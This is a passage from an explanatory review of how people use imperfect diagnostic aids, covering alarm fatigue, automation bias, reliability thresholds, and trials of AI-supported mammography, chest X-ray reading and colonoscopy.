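For the same reason, low blind compliance isn't always disuse, although Schuler and Yang call it "extreme disuse". A student who opens the photographs after every alarm is still using the alarm to decide when to look. With 30% of alarms false and the photographs available in half a second, that may be sensible.

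The students' scores for detecting people also stayed about the same with practice, while their tracking scores rose from 156 to 202 out of a possible 250 per quarter. They spent more time on the tracking display as the session went on, and Schuler and Yang think this probably explains the improvement. But the students were also getting more practice at tracking, and no group worked without the aid, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

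### From volunteers to professionals

The volunteers in these experiments had little at stake and, in most cases, used the aid for less than an hour, while a baggage screener has months to learn how an aid behaves. But participants in the dot task learned after every answer whether they had been right, and many workplaces lack such prompt feedback. A screener who lets through a bag with a knife in it may never find out, so more experience with an aid doesn't necessarily bring a better idea of how often it is right.

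The harm from disuse also depends on the operator's skill. An expert with a high d′ loses little by not moving a cutoff far enough, as with the strongest of the three hypothetical operators. Disuse could therefore be as common among professionals as among students but do much less harm, provided the professionals are better at the task.

Professionals are often no better than untrained people at matching faces. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained participants, though individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. In another study, people had to find a target among eight faces selected by recognition software. Students made errors on more than half the trials, and so did passport officers who used such software at work. Students therefore seem to be reasonable substitutes for passport officers in this kind of task. But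 forensic examiners with specialist training do outperform novices at face matching, and radiologists would presumably read mammograms better than students.

Artificial stimuli also affect the benchmark for combined performance. In the dot task, the aid's errors were unrelated to the image. When an aid and its operator share evidence, the true shortfall is smaller than the independent-error formula implies. But shared evidence cannot explain why an operator does worse than the aid alone, because following the aid every time would have been better. The finding that operators do worse than the aid alone is therefore more robust, and it held in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, where most of the systems made the same mistakes as a real network.

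The value of obeying the system depends on how the task is set up. Half the face pairs in those experiments were mismatches, whereas at a border nearly every traveller matches their passport photo. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) came closer to border conditions by using rare mismatches, faces that reflected London's ethnic mix, and the actual responses of a highly accurate system. The system helped people catch the mismatches but could also bias their decisions.

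## How do an aid's errors change what operators do?

A diagnostic aid can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Meyer argued in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) that operators respond to an aid in two separate ways, and that each kind of error should weaken a different response.

Schuler and Yang measured both compliance and reliance in their drone task. A fully compliant operator drops other work as soon as the alarm sounds. A fully reliant operator doesn't look at the underlying data until there is an alarm, and so has more attention for other tasks. Compliance should depend on the alarm's positive predictive value, which falls with false alarms, and reliance should depend on its negative predictive value, which falls with misses. Meyer's analysis therefore predicts that false alarms will reduce compliance but not reliance, and that misses will reduce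 reliance but not compliance.

### Where drone pilots looked

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested the prediction by tracking student pilots' eye movements. The 39 pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, zoomed in on each and reported what they saw. On the way, they searched the camera image for small camouflaged objects and watched for gauge readings that showed a system failure. Each pilot faced ten failures.

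One group had no aid, and another had a spoken or sounded alert that was always right. The other two had aids that Wickens and colleagues describe as 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid missed one failure and raised three false alarms, while the miss-prone aid missed three failures and raised one false alarm. Pilots knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, whether it tended to miss failures or raise false alarms.

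| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the camera image | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Share of gaze on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged objects found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to report a failure, when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

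(The first three rows come from quiet periods. "Busy" means that the pilot was inspecting a target.)

The miss-prone aid affected reliance, as predicted. Its users looked at the gauges more, and at the camera image less, than pilots with no aid did. But when the alert sounded, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid. Users of the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to look, then spent roughly another seven seconds making sure the alert was true.

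The false-alarm-prone aid caught nearly every failure, so its users had little need to check the gauges when it was silent. Unexpectedly, they looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, and almost as much as pilots with no aid.

The groups had only about ten pilots each, and the differences in finding camouflaged objects were not statistically significant. The unaided pilots' 19-second delay is also odd because on average they reported failures sooner than that, so the two averages may cover different events. The effect of workload is clearer. The imperfect aids hurt performance when the pilots were busy, but in quiet periods every group detected every failure, and all three aids cut the response time from about seven seconds to two or three.

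### Do false alarms damage both responses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran an experiment, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, to settle the question raised by the pilots' extra glances. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To tell whether the gauge showed a failure, they had to work out its value and compare it with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds.

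Each participant completed 80 trials after practice, and half of them contained a failure. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but gave false alarms on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 failures. For the first aid, 56% of alarms and all silences were right, and for the second these figures were reversed.

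Misses had the effects Meyer's analysis predicts. Participants with the miss-prone aid tracked worse than those with the perfect aid because they kept checking the gauge. When their aid sounded, they responded to the failure in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid.

False alarms harmed performance both before and after an alarm sounded. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm. Before any alarm had sounded, their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the unaided and perfect-aid groups. They also detected failures less well than the unaided group (a d′ of 2.0 against 3.0), while the miss-prone group, at 2.6, did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

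False alarms may make people distrust an aid's silence even when that silence is always right. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and more annoying, so people may conclude that the aid is bad overall, without separating its two kinds of error. Frequent sounds may also disrupt other work. Or participants may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubt this last explanation because the participants' decisions were slow, but it is more plausible than they allow. The aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials and was wrong almost half the time, so participants could expect to need the gauge reading on nearly every trial and might have looked early even if they still trusted the aid's silence.

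The result shows that compliance and reliance aren't fully independent, at least for this task. But misses reduced reliance and left compliance intact, so the result doesn't establish that the two are a single attitude. Dixon and colleagues add that a single underlying level of trust could still explain this pattern, if it affected one measure before the other.

In the blurred-digit task, Wiczorek and colleagues found the same one-way pattern with aids that made both kinds of error. They measured compliance by how far people moved their cutoffs after a red cue, and reliance by how far they moved them after a green one. Compliance was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But reliance depended on the red cues. People moved their cutoffs after a green cue when 95% of red cues were right, but not when only 75% were. Green cues were right 90% of the time in both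 groups. Participants saw a cue on every trial and learned afterwards whether it had been correct, so false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on an aid's silence at any sign that the aid is unreliable.

Other experiments have not found false alarms to be more harmful than misses. In a baggage-screening experiment in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, an aid that was right 95% of the time did no more damage when its errors were false alarms than when they were misses. In an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots whose traffic alert gave four false alarms for every miss were much better at detecting conflicts than those whose alert made the two errors equally often (d′ of 3.4 against 1.9), and their tracking error was about 11% lower. They responded about a second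 later in some conditions, which may have helped, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer.

The difference in the proportion of true alarms may explain much of the disagreement. About 70% of alarms were true in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, compared with 56% in Dixon and colleagues'. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to settings where most alarms are false. The benefit they found is also less certain than it appears, because they compared two separate groups of 12 pilots and could not fully explain such a large improvement.

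### Cry wolf and alarm fatigue

Researchers call it the *cry-wolf effect* when operators respond slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that is often false. In hospitals, *alarm fatigue* is the broader problem of staff becoming desensitised by the number of alarms, many of which are false or require no action.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted the alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco. Over 31 days, the monitors of 461 patients generated more than 2.5 million alarms. Most only appeared on a screen, but about 380,000 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. That is about one every eight minutes, and a nurse looking after two patients would hear twice as many. The researchers then examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% to be false.

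Hospitals can remove many alarms without better sensors. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a trial on a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center. Many of the ward's heart-rate alarms sounded briefly and then reset themselves, even if nobody came. Staff widened some limits and changed the remaining alarms so that they sounded until a nurse responded. The weekly number of audible alarms fell by 89%. Nurses are more likely to attend to each remaining alarm on a quieter ward, but the number of alarms doesn't measure whether they caught more emergencies.

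### When is it reasonable to ignore an alarm?

An operator who ignores an alarm that is nearly always false may be making a good decision. Parasuraman and Riley, who popularised the term "disuse" for the neglect of automation in 1997, wrote that false alarms commonly cause it, often because designers did not consider the base rate when they balanced false alarms against misses. In those cases, the neglect results from a design decision that the operator had no part in.

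The rule for acting on an alarm applies here too. If 11% of rhythm alarms are true, going to the bedside is worthwhile when missing a true one is more than about eight times as bad as a wasted trip. It clearly is when the nurse is free and the rhythm could be fatal. But a wasted trip does much more harm if the nurse has to leave another patient in the middle of a procedure, so the same nurse could reasonably answer one alarm and put off an identical one later.

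The drone pilots' neglect is harder to defend. About three-quarters of the alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid were true, yet when busy, its users caught only 42% of failures, while pilots with no aid caught 92%. They could have matched the unaided pilots by ignoring the aid and watching the gauges. Operators can reasonably give a low-quality alarm little weight, but its poor quality doesn't justify doing worse than they would without it, unless they gain something elsewhere. These pilots didn't, since all the groups reported on the main targets about equally well.

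People also make the opposite mistake of responding to a useless aid. In a 2001 experiment, Meyer had students inspect simulated products with a warning light that carried no information in some conditions. The students partly adjusted to the light's validity, but they kept responding to the uninformative light throughout the session. The light was especially hard to ignore when it was part of the image they were judging.

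### Is there a minimum reliability?

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability is below about 70%, a figure that is now widely quoted. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people using an imperfect aid and people working unaided. They scored each comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly harmed it, and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of +2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

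Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, checked this for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering whether to show air traffic controllers more of the warnings from a program that predicts conflicts. They dropped studies that lacked a proper unaided comparison, added three others, and replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how much an aid helped instead of only whether the difference was significant. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line was

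effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This crosses zero at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the effects. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues note that without those two studies, it would be impossible to locate a crossover point.

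More studies would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't produce a figure that holds for every task, partly because "reliability" depends on what researchers count. One aid in Rein and colleagues' table was 95% reliable, yet it caught only 40% of signals, and only 40% of its alarms were right. Signals were rare, so the aid earned most of its score by staying silent when there was no signal. Another aid, which was 75% reliable and caught 75% of signals, improved performance more than the 95% aid did.

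The conflict-prediction program's measured reliability depended heavily on whether correct silences were counted. When Rein and colleagues counted its silence about every pair of aircraft that came fairly near each other but did not conflict, its reliability was above the confidence interval. When they counted no silences, it was below the interval. They recommend counting a correct silence only if it gives the controller useful information. The "60% reliable" figure for the drone pilots' aids set four errors against ten failures and left out the long stretches in which the aid was correctly silent.

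The crossover point also depends on how well people do alone. An inspector who always follows a classifier that is right 70% of the time gains 10 percentage points of accuracy if they would have been right 60% of the time alone, but loses 20 if they would have been right 90% of the time. Even a poor aid can't harm an ideal operator with attention to spare, so any crossover point depends as much on how people misuse the aid, and how much of their attention it takes, as on the aid's quality.

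Most of the harm in the table comes from experiments in which people had other work to do. An aid that was right 67% of the time greatly helped people whose only task was searching a display, whereas Dixon and colleagues' aids, which were right 60% of the time, mostly harmed the performance of people who were also tracking a cursor. The seven-point difference in reliability is unlikely to explain such different results.

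### Errors of omission and commission

The imperfect aids in these experiments failed often, and their users knew it. With an aid that rarely fails, the greater danger is *automation bias*, in which people accept the aid's wrong output (an error of *commission*) or miss a problem it fails to report (an error of *omission*) when other evidence would have shown the error. *Complacency*, a closely related term, means checking an aid too little because it seems dependable, which leads most directly to errors of omission. Some researchers treat complacency and automation bias as one phenomenon.

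*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers had an automated aid that monitored the state of the aircraft and recommended responses. The other half had only the instruments, which both groups could see and which were always correct.

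The aid was right on 88% of events. Participants with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report, while those with instruments alone responded to 97% of the same events. Participants followed the aid's recommendation in about two-thirds of the cases where the instruments contradicted it. Unlike the omissions, these commission errors involved recommended actions, which are harder to question than a diagnosis, so they may overstate the problem for an aid that only reports a state.

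Professionals make the same mistakes. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews they would only have reduced it to idle. In another simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a program that flagged conflicts several minutes ahead. When it failed to flag one near the end, far fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they worked without the program.

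Adding a second person to the cockpit may not help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later found that two-person crews made both commission and omission errors as often as people flying alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omissions. This makes sense, since a trained person can question a wrong message but gets no cue when the aid misses a problem.

Feeling answerable for the result may make people check more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Careful pilots might also be more likely to report feeling accountable, so this comparison can't show that the feeling caused the checking. Pilots also tended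 to falsely remember seeing confirming evidence, so investigators can't rely on an operator's account of what they checked.

### Wrong prompts in medicine

Computer-aided detection software for mammography marks areas of an X-ray that may be cancer. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases with the software's output. Half the cases were cancers, and the software had marked the wrong place or nothing in an unusually large share of these. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software. The readers with the software detected fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that it had not marked properly.

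Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that calling this "over-reliance" can misrepresent its causes, and that the usual remedies, training and new procedures, won't address all of them. For example, a reader may look at the whole image as carefully as before but reasonably think a faint shadow is less likely to be cancer because the aid didn't mark it, so telling that reader to pay more attention would change nothing.

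In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
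|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong. Every case came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these cases the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. They had also first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them reason to expect far fewer errors than the 30% that followed.

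Language models produce wrong diagnoses fluently, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for those given unaltered advice.

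The loss is notable because the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had been trained to evaluate it critically. But the comparison group received good advice, so part of the 12-point gap may reflect the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors. A third group with no advice would separate the two effects.

### How can people both underuse and overtrust an aid?

The same behaviour can produce two findings that seem to conflict: people give good aids too little weight (disuse), and they follow bad output (automation bias). When an aid is wrong, any user, even an ideal one, will make more mistakes than an unaided person unless they ignore the aid completely or can see for certain that it is wrong.

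The dot task is an example, again with an operator whose d′ is 2 and an aid that is right 93% of the time. The table separates trials on which the aid is right from those on which it is wrong. A shift of 0.6 is typical of participants.

| Operator's strategy | Correct when the aid is right | Correct when the aid is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Shifts the cutoff by 0.6 | 95% | 66% | 93% |
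| Shifts the cutoff by 1.32 (best) | 99% | 37% | 95% |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 0% | 93% |

A drop in accuracy when the aid is wrong is weak evidence of overtrust, because it has to be compared with what the operator gained when the aid was right. The typical operator's accuracy fell from 84% to 66% on the trials where the aid was wrong, and an experimenter who looked only at those trials might diagnose automation bias. Across all the trials, however, the operator should have given the aid more weight, even though this would have lowered accuracy on the aid's errors to 37%. Many experiments make the comparison hard by including far more wrong outputs than a working aid would produce.

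This doesn't explain away every case. The dots were ambiguous, but the instruments in Skitka and colleagues' simulator were always correct, so a participant who read them had no reason to follow the aid against them. In tasks like that one, the important decision is whether to look. Checking is worthwhile when

probability that the aid is wrong × cost of the resulting error > cost of checking

On the brake-disc line where 1% of discs are cracked, about one green light in 940 is wrong. If a thorough examination takes a minute and always finds a crack, the inspector would need almost 16 hours to find one cracked disc among those with green lights, but only about six and a half minutes among those with red lights. A sensible inspector with limited time would examine the red ones and let most of the green ones through. That inspector will make errors of omission, and a manager who wants fewer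 of them has to provide more time or a quicker test.

Checking an aid is harder when operators are busy, because time spent on one disc or gauge is taken from other tasks. This fits the drone flights, where pilots caught every failure in quiet periods and many fewer when busy. Checking is easier when the raw evidence is quick to reach, as it was for the students in the surveillance task who could open the photographs in half a second. A convincing aid can also make checking seem unnecessary. In an experiment with augmented-reality headsets, people searched better with arrows and a small map showing where a target was than with a picture of the target. But on the rare occasions when the cue was wrong, people with the most helpful cue were also the most likely to follow it without examining the image.

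Operators judge how likely an aid is to be wrong largely from experience, which can mislead them in either direction. After a long run without errors, they check less, even if the run was luck or conditions have since changed. After a conspicuous failure, their trust drops sharply and recovers slowly. An operator could therefore trust an aid too much the day before a failure and too little for weeks afterwards, even though the aid's accuracy never changed.

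## Do outcomes improve when professionals use diagnostic aids?

A diagnostic aid can succeed or fail on three measures. Its own accuracy is how well it separates signal from noise when nobody intervenes. The accuracy of the aided decision is how often the operator is right after seeing the aid's output. The outcome is what then happens to the patient, the aircraft or the truck.

An accurate aid doesn't guarantee equally accurate decisions or better outcomes. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people using a highly accurate face-matching system still did worse than the system alone. A more accurate decision can also fail to improve the outcome. If an aid helps a radiologist find a tumour that would never have caused symptoms, which doctors call *overdiagnosis*, the diagnosis is correct but the patient is treated unnecessarily.

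Outcomes are the hardest of the three to study. A manufacturer can test a classifier on stored images without involving patients, but finding out whether patients do better takes years and many participants. In breast screening, for example, each round finds cancer in only about five women in 1,000.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Some of the best evidence comes from mammography, largely from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with an AI program called Transpara. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram.

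In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image without them. The program flagged about the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

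Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main result, the rate of *interval cancers*, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

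| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers in 44% fewer readings, and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

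Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours. Unless the difference is due to chance, most of the extra cancers must be ones that standard screening would have found in a later round, or that nobody would ever have found. Early detection helps only patients with the first kind.

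The types of cancer suggest that many of the extra detections were useful. Hernström and colleagues report that most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were *in situ* cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and are the usual source of worry about overdiagnosis. About half of these had the most aggressive grade, and none of the increase was in the least aggressive grade. Interval cancers with unfavourable features were also somewhat rarer with AI. For example, 38 were larger than 20 millimetres, compared with 48 under standard screening. But these numbers are small, and none of the published results shows whether fewer women died.

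The higher hit rate is also less direct evidence of benefit than it looks. The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, the extra detections alone would have raised its hit rate to 78.4%, accounting for over two-thirds of the improvement.

### Did the benefit come from routing or advice?

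Transpara did two jobs in the trial. It determined how many radiologists read each examination (routing), and it gave them scores and marks (advice).

The saving in work came from routing most examinations to a single reading. Every examination in the AI group had one reading, and the 3,800 with a score of 10 and the 368 that the software failed to score had a second. Radiologists sent 2,023 difficult cases to consensus meetings, where two radiologists read each one again. That makes 61,257 readings, almost exactly the published total. The trial counted readings, not minutes, so the saving in time may be smaller if checking scores and marks slowed each reading.

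Routing alone would probably have reduced detection. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. The loss should be smaller if the second reader stays on the riskiest cases. In earlier studies of stored images, the same version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Routing would still be expected to miss some cancers, yet detection in the trial rose by 1.4 per 1,000, so the advice most likely accounts for the increase.

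This is an inference, because the trial had only two groups. To separate the effects directly, researchers would need a group with two readers and full advice, and another with routing but no visible scores or marks. Routing can also act as advice, because a radiologist reading a list of high-risk examinations knows that cancer is more common there and can accept weaker evidence of it. Hernström and colleagues hoped that this knowledge would help readers miss fewer cancers in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones, which is how an operator should behave under the contingent criterion model.

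Studies from other countries fit this account. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues describe, two radiologists read every mammogram with AI support, so the workload did not fall. They found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in an earlier group of similar women. Two studies in Sweden and Hungary used AI more as an extra reader, or to send cases for further review, and found only 4–5% more cancers.

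Large programmes that adopted AI outside a randomised trial have also reported gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. The German software warned radiologists when they judged an examination normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues, who ran the study, attributed the detection of 204 cancers to these warnings, although a second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. The Danish study compared earlier and later years, and the German radiologists chose when to use the software, so other differences could explain part of both gains.

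The radiologists in MASAI recalled only 39% of the women the program flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall them by default. If they had recalled all of them, there would have been many more false alarms.

### A better classifier without better readings

An AI helped radiologists much less in an experiment with chest X-rays. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide remote readings. The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

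The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. So the radiologists could use additional information, but they combined what they knew badly with the AI's predictions.

The radiologists moved their probability estimates towards the AI's predictions. Their accuracy improved when the AI was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. Seeing its predictions also helped when radiologists were unsure of their own reading and hurt when they were confident. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

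To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal decision-maker who uses Bayes' rule. They needed each radiologist's assessment of the same X-ray with and without the AI. Some participants read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient to make them less likely to remember the case. Another group read each case unaided and then again with the AI.

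In the model that fitted best, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own readings of the same X-ray, which is correlation neglect. Of the two, only correlation neglect can explain the harm, because in the model someone who just underweights a useful prediction still does better with it than without it.

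"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since most of the conditions have no definitive test. The patients had been treated long before, so the participants' answers could not affect them. The experiment therefore measures aided decisions but does not directly measure outcomes. Its classifier dates from 2019, and a newer one might bring larger gains even to people who combine evidence poorly.

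### Has the result held up?

Later studies support parts of the original study's conclusions, but none is a full replication with new radiologists. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists. He converted each probability they gave into a yes or no and compared it with the specialists' verdict. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, so radiologists made about five fewer errors per 1,000 judgements when they used the AI.

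Martin mainly studied which radiologists benefit from AI. Those who were less accurate gained more, as did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy, in each case with the other trait held constant. He estimates that a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above average in this match would gain about 1.7 percentage points, while one with the opposite traits would lose about 0.7. The result for confidence makes sense, since people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to listen to the AI. But it is fragile, because it was not significant in two of the experiment's three designs taken separately, or with another common way of measuring the match.

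*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. The participants again gave the AI too little weight, so automation neglect does not seem to depend on how precise an aid's output is. They gave it more weight if they believed it was more accurate.

Studies of daily practice may eventually provide more evidence on outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists over five years of using AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. So far it describes when they agree and disagree with the software. The researchers plan to use the software's gradual introduction to estimate its effects on deaths and complications.

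Radiologists gained a lot in MASAI and little with chest X-rays, and the difference between the tasks may be part of the reason. A radiologist who reads thousands of mostly normal mammograms can overlook a small tumour, and a mark on the image corrects that error without requiring the radiologist to combine probabilities. Radiologists in MASAI also had instructions for handling the highest scores, and months of practice in which they learned what further tests had found. Participants in the chest X-ray experiment were given only probabilities and had to work out for themselves how to use them. No study has varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

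### Is the pair better than its better member?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most extensive comparison of people, AI systems and combinations of the two. This meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. The tasks included medical diagnosis, spotting fake reviews and writing.

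Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. A researcher who reports only the first comparison can therefore call an aid a success when the AI would have done better by itself.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI raised performance 0.46 above theirs. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to accept advice about it. The shortfall with a superior AI also fits the laboratory evidence of disuse.

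Decision tasks, which include diagnosis, showed losses on average, while creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, showed gains. Only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from creative tasks, and their average gain was not significantly different from zero.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and current AI systems are far more capable. If the pattern still holds, then as systems improve, the AI alone will more often outperform both the person alone and the two together. People might still do much better with such a system than alone. The averages also come mostly from short experiments, often with participants who had no professional experience with the task.

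*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes those short experiments. Most had not told participants after each case whether they were right. Those that did tended to find better results for the human-AI combination. Explanations from the AI seemed to help when participants also got this feedback, and were associated with worse results when they did not. The studies differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish that feedback was the cause, but it suggests that experiments without feedback underestimate what people can achieve once they have had a chance to learn how good an aid is.

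### Do aids build or erode skill?

People may become better at using an aid with practice, but worse at working without it. Results from MASAI hint at the first effect. Radiologists with AI found 20% more cancers than those without it in the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Subtracting the interim results from the full results gives 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had got used to the program and trusted it more after seeing its successes. With so few cancers, the change could also be due to chance.

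A Polish study raised concern about the second effect. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can highlight possible growths on the screen in real time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening among the areas where randomised trials provide the strongest evidence of benefit.

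In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors perform when such a program is switched off. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

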